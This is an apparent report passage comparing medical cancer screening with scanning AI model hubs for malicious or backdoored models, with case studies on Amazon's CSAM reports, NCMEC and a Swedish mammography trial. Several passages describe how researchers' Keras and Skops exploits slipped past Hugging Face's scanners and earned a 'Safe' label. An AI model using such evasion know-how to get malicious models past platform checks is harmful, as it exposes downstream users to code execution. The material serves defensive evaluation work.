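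One cause is that people get used to answering "no". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a response bias in which searchers give that answer more and more quickly, sometimes before they have looked properly. People may also demand stronger evidence before they answer "yes", which is called a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

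Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but some of those misses have other causes, such as tumours that are barely visible.

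Most remedies have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cancers into the workload did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

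Only about 1.4% of the models that reviewers of static flags open are malicious, which is near the bottom of Wolfe's range. At 24 reviews a day, a reviewer would open a malicious one about every three days. Hiring more people would shorten the queue without changing the share of malicious models in it. A second test would raise that share, since at least two in five of the 5 to 12 models per 10,000 that both kinds of scanner might flag would be malicious.

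This affects the earlier comparison between designs, which assumed that reviewers never err. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of malicious models when they read all 565 static flags, but only 7% when they read just the dozen or fewer that ModelShield also flagged. On average, they would find 5.6 of the eight malicious models by reading all the flags and 4.7 by reading the shorter list. Reading all the flags would then find about one more malicious model instead of three, for at least 47 times as many reviews. These error rates come from people looking at pictures, and the effect may be weaker in someone who reads code with a checklist. A platform could measure the effect by timing its reviewers and planting a few known cases.

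### Alert fatigue among security analysts

Companies that monitor their own networks have dealt with long queues of mostly false alarms for decades, and they call the effect on analysts alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as occurring when at least one of three measurements exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the decline in the quality of analysts' decisions. On the first measure, the team of five described above would leave 15% of its flags undecided every day.

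Alert volumes in cybersecurity can be far larger than on a model platform. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37% of executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. It also calculates that, with typical false alarm rates and the data volumes of 2011, false alarms alone would occupy more than 37,000 analysts on each shift. No company employs that many analysts, so a company in this position has to leave most alerts unopened or make its detectors less sensitive.

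There is less direct evidence that false alarms wear analysts down and cause them to miss attacks. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites *99% False Positives*, a 2022 qualitative study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic of how analysts see their alarms. The study can show that analysts find the alarms burdensome, but not how many attacks they miss as a result. The prevalence experiments are better evidence of missed targets, though they don't separate boredom from a sensible adjustment to how rare the targets are.

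### Reports of child sexual abuse to NCMEC

The best-documented case of overloaded reviewers involves the CyberTipline, the reporting system run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material there once they become aware of it, and NCMEC passes the reports to police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study of the system, draws on interviews with 66 people in industry, policing and civil society.

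Many of those interviewed thought the system enormously valuable, but police officers were overwhelmed, only partly because of the number of reports. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, an officer might have two reports, each about a person who uploaded a single illegal image. One might lead nowhere and the other might uncover a child whom the uploader was still abusing, but neither report would indicate which to investigate first. Officers can put urgent cases first only if the reports contain information that identifies those cases.

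Some of the workload arose because platforms had skipped reviews. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the platform viewed it first. Platforms often report automatically when a file matches a database of known images, and many don't record whether anyone looked. Police may then have to apply for a warrant because the platform skipped a short review. Files that people had shared widely out of outrage or as a bad joke caused a great deal of this work, because they are still illegal but seldom lead to an offender.

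Delay also destroyed evidence, because platforms at the time had to keep reported material for only 90 days and had often deleted it before an officer followed up. The queueing formula doesn't account for a deadline like this one, after which a review may be worthless.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the industry's reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC saves labour by using software that recognises copies of files its staff have already labelled. This is effective because only about 21 million of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies submitted that year were unique. A model platform could likewise apply one verdict to every identical copy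 of a flagged file.

### Amazon's million reports from training data

About 5% of the 2025 reports came from one account, Amazon AI Services. Amazon had scanned billions of images, videos and other items from the public web before using them to train its models. It removed and reported 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM. NCMEC stated that the reports "contained no actionable information", and they did not identify offenders or victims. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

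Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon (2026) disclosed in an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley that human review had found 99.60% of them to be false positives. Amazon had confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671. The PPV was therefore 0.4%, lower than that of the hypothetical scanner at a base rate of one in 2,500.

Yet the scanner's false positive rate must have been low. If Amazon scanned at least a billion items, it wrongly flagged at most about 0.11% of the harmless ones. Nearly all of the flags were still wrong because there were at most four or five confirmed cases per million items.

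Amazon's mistake was to use one threshold for both deletion and reporting. A developer loses almost nothing by deleting a million harmless items from a collection of billions, so a PPV of 0.4% is good enough for deletion, but it is far too low for a report to the authorities. Another part of the company, Amazon Photos, already had people verify each match before counting it as positive. Amazon says the service reported 21,437 images in 2025, linked to 3,069 accounts, which give investigators somewhere to start. Reporting first is appealing because checking 1.1 million items at a minute each would have taken over 18,000 hours, but it leaves that work to someone else.

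The false flags also got into public statistics. Reports to NCMEC with a connection to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, and according to NCMEC, 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's bulk reports. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* pointed out that nearly 80% of such reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. Techdirt took them to be reports of known CSAM found in training data, but Amazon's later review contradicts that. NCMEC's total of 21.3 million still includes the retracted reports.

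The 99.60% figure comes from Amazon, which has an obvious interest in having found little CSAM in its training data. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and holds a seat on its board. NCMEC still named Amazon AI Services among the companies most of whose reports didn't indicate a jurisdiction. By early 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvement in the account's reports. Amazon says it has added filters to reduce false positives and now supplies web addresses where it has them, so that NCMEC can ask the host to take the material down.

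### How a Swedish trial divided radiologists' time

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that tested whether AI could be used to choose which scans need a second reading. Software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of all scans. Radiologists first read each scan unaided, then looked at any suspicious spots the software had marked on the higher-scoring scans.

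In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. The table combines results from both papers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
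| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per cancer found | 181 | 419 |

Radiologists with AI support did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with practically the same number of false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure.

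The designers also used the prevalence effect. They showed radiologists the risk scores to tell them how common cancer was among the scans they were reading, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Radiologists did not simply defer to the software. They were told to call back women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of them. The trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks on the images, and it tested one product in one region of a country where radiologists already call back few women.

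A platform could divide its reviewers' time similarly. Having two people read each of the 141 daily flags would take 71 hours, but having one person read each flag and a second read only the riskiest tenth would take 39. The comparison with mammography is limited, because a radiologist read every scan in the trial, including those with the lowest scores. People cannot look at every upload to a platform, so its software clears most artifacts alone, which the trial did not test.

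### Choosing which biological tools to assess

Some dangers cannot be reviewed quickly. Certain AI tools design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate, and an expert has to study each one to judge whether somebody could use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that in 2025 RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of them in depth. They considered what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how available it was.

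RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The team selected state-of-the-art tools, so the 23% rated Red is not an estimate of the prevalence among all AI biological tools. Almost half of the selected tools deserved further attention, which suggests that the selection made good use of scarce experts.

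The assessment covered 57 tools, so the number of Red tools among the other 1,074 is unknown. If only 1% of those were Red, there would be about 11, nearly as many as the assessment found. Experts could assess a random sample of 60 for about the same effort as the original 57. Even if none were Red, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit at 5%, or about 50 tools, so doubling the total effort would still leave the number very uncertain.

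The list also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Over 60% of the Red tools are open source, so nobody can recall those. RAND is building an observatory that will eventually search for new tools automatically and use a language model to read their technical descriptions and rank them for expert review. That would be a full screen, and RAND could measure how often it misses dangerous tools only by having experts assess some of the tools it ranks low.

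## When a screen does more harm than good

A screen can help nobody even if it has an accurate test, a sensible threshold and enough reviewers. Doctors have run cancer screening programmes that found many cancers without measurably reducing deaths. Three of those programmes failed in ways that could also happen on a model platform.

### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

The best-known checklist for deciding whether to screen comes from *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a World Health Organization book. The right-hand column of the table adapts the checklist's ten criteria to dangerous models.

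| Criterion | What it asks of a screen for dangerous models |
| --- | --- |
| The condition is an important health problem | Evidence of harm to people, beyond a count of flags |
| An accepted treatment exists | An action that prevents the harm, such as a hold before anyone downloads the file |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Enough reviewers and, for CSAM adapters, someone who may lawfully examine them |
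| The disease has a recognisable early stage | Time between upload and first victim in which a test can work |
| A suitable test exists | Error rates measured on the platform's own files |
| The test is acceptable to the population | Uploaders who tolerate scans and holds, and can appeal |
| Doctors understand the natural history of the disease | Knowledge of which artifacts go on to hurt someone, and how soon |
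| Doctors agree on whom to treat | A written case definition, with demonstrations settled in advance |
| The cost of finding cases is in balance with other spending | A cost per find that compares well with other ways to protect users |
| Case-finding is a continuing process | Scans of new and changed files, and rescans as scanners improve |

The hardest criterion for a platform to meet is probably understanding the natural history, the course a disease takes if nobody treats it. For malicious code, download counts give a rough idea of exposure, but not of infections. Researchers know even less about the harm backdoors do, since they have mostly studied ones they planted themselves.

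Removing malicious code is effective because people can't be infected by a file they can't download. Removing a model that has been stripped of its refusals does less good, since a determined user can strip them from the original model again.

The ten criteria from 1968 don't include proof that screening reduces deaths. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers, has a longer list that includes high-quality randomised trials showing that a programme reduces deaths or illness (*Screening for neuroblastoma*, 2015). Screening for neuroblastoma failed even though the disease seemed to meet most of the 1968 criteria.

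### Infant tumours that would have disappeared

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of nerve tissue that affects about one child in 7,000. According to Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*, babies diagnosed before their first birthday do much better than older children, and a cheap urine test, done by blotting a wet nappy, detects nine in ten affected children. Screening began in Kyoto in 1973 and spread across Japan in the mid-1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that the survival rate of patients in Kyoto rose from 17.1% to 72.2%.

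That improvement was misleading, because some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment. Suppose that 17 of every 100 diagnosed children survive. If screening finds another 100 children whose tumours would have vanished anyway, 117 of 200 now survive, or 59%, although the same 83 children die. Adding about 200 such children to the original 100 would produce the whole rise to 72%. Better treatment may explain part of the actual increase, but the survival rate alone doesn't show how much.

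Finding such tumours is overdiagnosis, the correct detection of something that would never have caused harm. A second test can correct a false positive, but an overdiagnosed child really has the tumour, so a more accurate test will only confirm it.

Two studies avoided the problem by comparing deaths across whole populations. *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma* (Woods, Gao and colleagues, 2002) covered Quebec, and *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) covered six German states. Some of the figures below come from the UK committee's review and a later commentary, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021).

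| | Quebec | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age at testing | Three weeks and six months | About one year |
| Screening period | 1989–1994 | 1995–2000 |
| Children offered the test | About 500,000 | 2,581,188 |
| Comparison group | 2.4 million births in unscreened areas | 2,117,600 children in other states |
| PPV | 52% | 8.5% |
| Diagnoses, screened against unscreened | 118 against 54.5 expected | 14.2 against 7.3 per 100,000 |
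| Deaths per 100,000, screened against unscreened | 4.8 against 3.3 to 5.3 | 1.3 against 1.2 |

Screening roughly doubled diagnoses in Quebec and Germany but did not lower deaths in either place. The areas were not chosen at random, and so few children died that a small benefit remains possible. In Quebec, the death rate was 1.39 times that of the rest of Canada, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 2.30. But the German result was still the same after at least ten years of follow-up, with 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in the screened population and 3.8 in the control population.

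The PPV was six times higher in Quebec than in Germany, but this made no difference to deaths. The German test was accurate, giving a false positive for only about 0.11% of children, roughly a fiftieth of the rate for the four static scanners that Ali and Case ran on Hugging Face models. Schilling and colleagues' counts for the 1,475,773 children tested show what went wrong.

| Test result | Neuroblastomas | Deaths |
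| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 149 | 3 |
| Negative | 55 | 14 |
| Share that the test caught | 73% | 18% |

The test caught most of the tumours but few of the deadly ones. If early treatment had saved some of the children who tested positive, the screened group should have had a lower death rate than the control group. Schilling and colleagues estimate that 7 in 100,000 screened children were overdiagnosed, which is about 103 of the 149. Woods explains that the test often misses the dangerous tumours because they don't release the chemicals it measures or they grow too fast. Others resist treatment even when they are small.

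Japan halted its programme in 2003, three months after the health ministry convened a committee to review it. It did so despite a Japanese study that had found 72% fewer neuroblastoma deaths among children who took part. Only 10% of the children in that study had not taken part, and they may have been at higher risk of dying from other causes too. The researchers planned to check this, but the ministry refused them access to death certificates, according to Katanoda. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) reports that deaths in Osaka did not rise after the programme ended.

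The United States and Canada had considered screening every newborn. Woods cites an estimate that waiting for the Quebec results spared 9,200 children there from unnecessary treatment and another 5,000 from false positives. By that estimate, overdiagnosis would have affected almost twice as many children as false positives.

A model scanner can fail in the same way if it mostly catches crude malware that few people would have downloaded. Suppose a platform has 100 dangerous models. Ninety-five are crude and would each reach two people, while five are well disguised and would each reach 2,000. A scanner that catches every crude model and no disguised one has a sensitivity of 95% but protects only 190 of 10,190 people, or 1.9%.

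On Hugging Face, 35 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case list had no downloads when their tool found them. This is some evidence that many malicious models would go unused even without a screen, but the tool may also have found some of them before anyone had time to download them, as a good screen should. A platform that reports removing nearly all its malicious models before the first download may therefore have an excellent screen, or it may be removing models that few people would have downloaded anyway.

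### Thyroid ultrasound in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reports that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold over about two decades while the death rate from the disease stayed flat.

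Nearly everyone diagnosed had treatment, and about two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed and need hormone replacement for life. Among more than 15,000 surgical patients, 11% developed underactive parathyroid glands, which disturbs calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord, according to insurance claims data reported in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*.

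Ahn, Kim and Welch compared national trends rather than running a trial, so something other than screening might have caused the rise. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) tested this possibility with the medical records of 5,796 patients. Between 1999 and 2008, diagnoses rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, and tumours under 20 millimetres accounted for 94.4% of the increase. A new cause of cancer should have produced more large tumours as well. The share of tumours found through screening rose from 15% to 56%.

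Diagnoses then peaked at 115 per 100,000 in 2012. They fell to 63.5 by 2015, after Korean doctors and the public began to worry about overdiagnosis. Deaths in the population did not change noticeably, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*.

*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that thyroid cancer mortality among 434,228 patients was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. The researchers ask whether doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients. That may be so, but the death rate among patients also rises when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, for the same reason that Kyoto's survival rate improved when doctors there started finding such tumours.

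The Korean failure began with a cheap, sensitive test for something very common. Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote a paper on it, told The ASCO Post that very many people have thyroid nodules and that doctors could call a high proportion of them cancer. The ability to run code is similarly common among AI models. Nobody in Korea had decided to screen the whole country for thyroid cancer, but clinics earned money from each scan and the biopsies that followed. A platform can end up in the same position by adding cheap scanners one at a time, especially if their vendors advertise how many problems the scanners find.

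The way a platform combines its scanners can make this worse. Hugging Face's final label is the most severe verdict from any of them, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, report. If scanners make independent errors with false positive rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the rate for the combined label is:

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × …

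Four scanners that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files would together flag 3.9%. In a test by Digregorio and colleagues, a harmless Keras model was labeled "Unsafe" because it contained a custom layer that did nothing.

### Ovarian screening and surgery on healthy women

Ovarian cancer screening in the United States harmed women mainly through false positives. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial randomly assigned 39,105 women to screening and 39,111 to usual care between 1993 and 2001. According to OncLive's *Study Results Show Ovarian Cancer Deaths Are Not Reduced by Early Detection*, the screened women had a yearly blood test for six years and a yearly ultrasound for four, and researchers followed both groups for up to 13 years. Buys and colleagues published the results in 2011.

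| | Screening | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ovarian cancers | 212 | 176 |
| Deaths from ovarian cancer | 118 | 100 |
| Women with a false positive | 3,285 | – |
| Of those, women who had surgery | 1,080 | – |
| Of those, women with a serious complication | 163 | – |

About five women had surgery after a false alarm for each ovarian cancer in the screened group, and more women had serious complications from that surgery than died of the disease. The difference in deaths between the groups could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from an 18% reduction to a 71% increase. The trial was designed to detect a 35% reduction (I.M. Matters, 2011), so it could have missed a small benefit. Follow-up to a median of 15 years still found no reduction in deaths, according to *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer*.

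Screening also failed to find most of the cancers early. NEJM Clinician reports that 69% of those it detected were already at a late stage, compared with 78% under usual care. One possible reason is that aggressive ovarian tumours can develop between yearly tests.

The surgery was part of finding out whether a woman had cancer, so confirming a flag was itself harmful. A better second stage can reduce this harm. In a later British trial, two-stage screening led to about two false-positive operations per cancer found, compared with ten for ultrasound alone, according to *Department of Error* (2016), a correction to the trial's results. Fewer operations are a benefit, but Quebec's respectable PPV shows that they would not be enough to justify a screen.

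Holding a file for review harms a platform's honest uploaders, and scanning it late does not protect anyone who has already downloaded it. Finishing the scan before the file becomes public avoids the second problem, whereas a yearly scan of the platform would mostly find malware after it had done its damage.

### Wrongful removals, lost demonstrations and diverted reviewers

Wrongly removing a model can harm its many users as well as its uploader. JFrog found a legitimate model with 3 million downloads a month marked "suspicious". Withholding it would block about 100,000 downloads a day, many of them probably by automated systems that would then stop working.

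Removing researchers' harmless demonstrations also does harm, though less obviously, because platforms learn from them. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn software. Each flaw let a model run arbitrary code. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded working exploits to test whether its scanners would detect them. The scanners missed several, which nobody would have learned if the platform had banned such files. Requiring advance permission seems better than banning these files or allowing them freely, since it lets researchers test the scanners while the platform keeps strangers from downloading the exploits.

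Reviewers who are busy with false flags cannot do other work. Reading all 565 static flags in Ali and Case's sample would take as long as checking the 20 fastest-rising repositories every day for four weeks. The flags included eight malicious models, most of which probably had few users. The fake Privacy Filter appeared on the trending list. Reading the flags might still do more good than checking the trending list, but a platform should compare the two before committing its staff.

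### False reassurance

A screen can also do harm when it clears a file and users stop taking precautions because of the clean result. For AI models, the best evidence on this comes from Digregorio and colleagues. Two of their exploits were files in the Skops format, which Hugging Face had promoted as a secure alternative to pickle, and loading either file opened a command shell. None of Hugging Face's scanners supported the format, and both files got the same results.

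| Scanner | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| PickleScan | "not a pickle" |
| ClamAV, a general antivirus program | "No issue" |
| Protect AI | "No issue" |
| JFrog | "not a model" |
| Hugging Face's final label | "Safe" |

The scanners had found nothing because they had not checked for this kind of attack, yet the platform labeled the files safe. The Skops developers had already fixed both flaws, so the exploits threatened only people with older versions. Hugging Face may also have changed its labels since the 2025 test. But scanners will always miss attacks in formats they don't support, and the platform could easily have used a neutral label such as "not scanned".

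The same team surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had shared or loaded models. The team did not tell respondents that the survey was about security. Each person saw short programs that load a model and rated how comfortable they would be running them.

| Setting in the program | Average comfort, out of 10 | People worried about malicious code, of 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
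| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, full loading | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 |

Some increase in comfort was justified, because both settings block certain attacks. But several of the flaws the researchers discovered were in Keras's safe mode, and Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treated the setting as a security boundary. Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading models from hubs with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

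A simple calculation shows when such comfort could outweigh the benefit of a screen. Let *r*₀ be the share of users who load files without precautions when there is no screen, *r*₁ the larger share who do so when there is one, and *S* the share of dangerous downloads that the screen stops. The screen leaves more people exposed if:

(1 − *S*) × *r*₁ > *r*₀, which is the same as *S* < 1 − *r*₀ / *r*₁

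Suppose that survey respondents who weren't worried would take no precautions. In the Keras question, their number rose from 9 to 45, so a screen with that effect would have to stop 80% of dangerous downloads to break even. In the PyTorch question, their number rose from 25 to 40, which puts the break-even point at about 38%. PickleScan flagged 23 of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main scan, or 56%, which is between the two break-even points. A screen stops nothing in a format it doesn't support (*S* = 0), so any reassurance it gives about that format is harmful.

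These break-even points are rough. The survey was small, its participants were recruited through social media and personal contacts, and it measured reported feelings rather than behavior. The two questions were also about settings in a program, which may affect people more or less than a label on a web page. A platform could get better figures by showing different labels to different users and recording how many choose a safer way to load the file.

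### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Unlike tumours, attackers can learn about a screening programme and adapt to it. Keras's developers fixed one of the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues had reported by letting models import functions only from a short list of trusted modules. The team then found a way to switch off safe mode using functions inside Keras itself, and the developers had to block those too. A scanner's sensitivity can therefore fall within weeks of its release, while a mammogram that works this year should work about as well next year. Attackers can also choose when their code runs or replace a harmless payload with a dangerous one, so a model has no fixed natural history for researchers to study.

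Adaptation can also work in a platform's favour. A screen may deter people from uploading crude malware, whereas a mammogram cannot prevent a tumour. Nobody has measured this deterrent effect on model platforms.

Repeating a test is much easier for a platform than for a medical trial. The PLCO trial needed tens of thousands of women to come back every year, but one computer running PickleScan at 0.07 seconds per model could rescan all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face in about 64 hours. Once developers update a scanner to detect a new attack, the platform can check every old file for it that week. The rescan cannot help people who have already loaded a malicious file, and reviewing the flags would still be slow.

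A platform can also undo most of its mistakes, whereas Korean surgeons could not replace a thyroid they had removed. PyPI's administrators, for example, can restore a quarantined project intact. Some consequences are harder to reverse, such as lost users, a missed deadline, damage to the uploader's reputation or, most seriously, a wrongful report to the police.

Overdiagnosis also does less damage to a platform than to a patient. A child with a harmless tumour may go through surgery and chemotherapy, but deleting real malware that nobody would have downloaded injures no one. It does waste reviewers' time and make the screen look better than it is.

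The harms and benefits of screening a platform fall on different people, though. A woman who has a mammogram accepts the risk of a false alarm in the hope of living longer. An uploader faces that risk so that strangers can download files more safely, and has less reason to consider this fair.

### The case for screening with a low PPV

The best argument for a screen whose flags are nearly all wrong is that a wrong flag can do little harm. Running ModelShield on all 565 models that the static scanners flagged would take about 2.8 hours of computer time and cost less than a dollar at the rental price used earlier. The uploader of a harmless model would typically wait a few seconds longer and might never know about the flag. When the harm is this small, a PPV of 1.4% is acceptable, and one of 0.1% might be too. The women in the PLCO trial, by contrast, suffered because a positive result often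 led to an operation.

Most of the harm that a screen could prevent comes from the few malicious models that become popular. Stopping one such model on its first day could justify the small amount of computer time that the screen wastes on thousands of harmless files.

Finally, the measured base rates come from platforms that already screen. If Hugging Face stopped scanning, attackers would have less reason to hide or go elsewhere, and the rate might rise considerably. Using today's low base rate to argue against scanning could therefore be a mistake, like cancelling a vaccination programme because the disease has become rare.

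This argument supports cheap automatic follow-up far better than it supports public warnings or human review, which cost more per false alarm. It also assumes that the screen can catch the rare models that reach thousands of people. The low cost of false alarms doesn't help if the screen misses those models because skilled attackers evade it, as the urine test missed the deadliest neuroblastomas.

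### Go, restrict or stop

A platform can decide what to do with a screen by answering three questions in order.

1. Would the artifacts that it catches otherwise have harmed people, and does the platform act in time to prevent it? If not, stop. If nobody knows, restrict the screen to a trial that produces no public labels or removals.
2. Does the planned action do more good than harm once the platform has counted wrongful actions, review hours, lost research and misplaced trust? If it does so only for some file formats, or only for a milder action, restrict the screen to those. If it never does, stop.
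3. Would the same money and staff protect more people if the platform used them elsewhere? If so, move them. Otherwise, go ahead.

The table applies the test to some of the screens discussed so far.

| Screen | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urine tests for neuroblastoma | Stop | Finding tumours early did not lower deaths |
| Running new uploads that static scanners flag, with a short hold | Go | It stops some real malware, and false alarms cost little |
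| A public "Unsafe" label on every static flag | Restrict | Nearly all the labels would be wrong, but the flags can trigger a second test |
| Human review of every static flag on existing repositories | Stop | Each find would take about 1,400 hours |
| Detectors that look for backdoors in weights | Restrict | Their false positive rates on real uploads and the harm they would prevent are both unknown |

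A restricted screen also needs an end date, to be extended only if new evidence supports the screen. Japan tested infants nationwide for about 18 years before a committee asked whether the programme worked. The decision to stop it then took three months.

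## Running the screen and auditing its results

England screened women for cervical cancer with smear tests for more than twenty years with little effect, then got much better results from the same test by organising the programme properly. A nurse or doctor takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory checks them for changes that might lead to cancer. The test has low sensitivity and low specificity. Model platforms will probably have to rely on mediocre scanners too, so how England ran its programme is relevant to them.

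### Cervical screening before and after 1988

Cervical screening in England began in 1964. Quinn, Babb and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of screening on incidence of and mortality from cancer of cervix*, blame its early failure mainly on poor organisation. Most smears went to women already seeing a doctor about pregnancy, contraception or a gynaecological problem. About 70% of invasive cancers occurred in women over 40, and more than 90% of those patients had never had a smear. Clinics also failed to follow up some women with abnormal results.

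In 1988 the health service set up a national system to invite women for smears and recall them at regular intervals, and it tightened quality standards. From 1990 it also gave family doctors financial incentives to take part.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the target age group with a recent smear | 42% in 1988 | 85% in 1994 |
| Invasive cancers per 100,000 women a year | 14 to 16, from 1971 to the mid-1980s | just over 10 in 1995 |
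| Deaths per 100,000 women a year | 6.1 in 1987 | 3.7 in 1997 |

Before 1988, the number of cervical smears that laboratories examined grew by 6–8% a year, but the rate of invasive cancer stayed level. The rate fell only once screening reached the women most at risk.

### The dispute over how many deaths it prevented

Deaths had been falling since 1950, so screening cannot have caused the whole decline. Quinn and colleagues attribute the long fall among older women to other causes. They estimate that screening prevented about 800 deaths in 1997 among women under 55, whose generation had a much higher risk than their mothers'.

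Peto, Gilham and colleagues (2004), in *The cervical cancer epidemic that screening has prevented in the UK*, estimated that screening would eventually prevent up to 5,000 deaths a year as the high-risk generations grew older. They warn that this estimate is substantially uncertain because it depends on how many of these women would have died without screening.

Raffle, Alden and colleagues, in *Outcomes of screening to prevent cancer*, are more concerned about the programme's harms and more sceptical about why it worked. Bristol had high coverage and good quality control in the 1970s and 1980s, yet its death rate did not fall significantly until the national changes. Raffle and colleagues suspect that deaths fell because laboratories began to call more smears abnormal and doctors treated more women. They calculate that 1,000 women must be screened for 35 years to prevent one death, and that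 for each death prevented, more than 150 women get an abnormal result and over 50 are treated. At least 80% of the high-grade abnormalities would never have become cancer.

Later work supports a large benefit. In *Impact of cervical screening on cervical cancer mortality* (2016), Landy, Pesola and colleagues compared the screening records of 11,619 women who had cervical cancer with those of women who did not. They concluded that screening prevents 70% of deaths from the disease, according to Queen Mary University of London's *More than two thirds of cervical cancer deaths prevented by screening*. This figure is uncertain too, because women who attend screening may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their risk. But none of these researchers argues that the programme prevented no deaths, and Bristol's experience suggests that better coverage was only part of the reason for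 the programme's success.

### Re-reviewing old verdicts

A platform can check its screen by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of artifacts. The sample should include artifacts whose flags the first reviewer confirmed, artifacts whose flags the first reviewer dismissed, and artifacts that the scanner cleared. The second reviewer must not see the earlier verdicts, because people tend to agree with an earlier decision.

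Such a check needs a large sample. Suppose reviewers confirm two of the 141 daily flags in the earlier example and dismiss the other 139. A second reviewer rereads 300 dismissed flags, which takes 75 hours, and finds no dangerous models. By the rule of three, up to 1% of dismissed flags could still point to dangerous models, or about 1.4 a day. The first reviewers could therefore be missing as many as two in five of the dangerous models they review.

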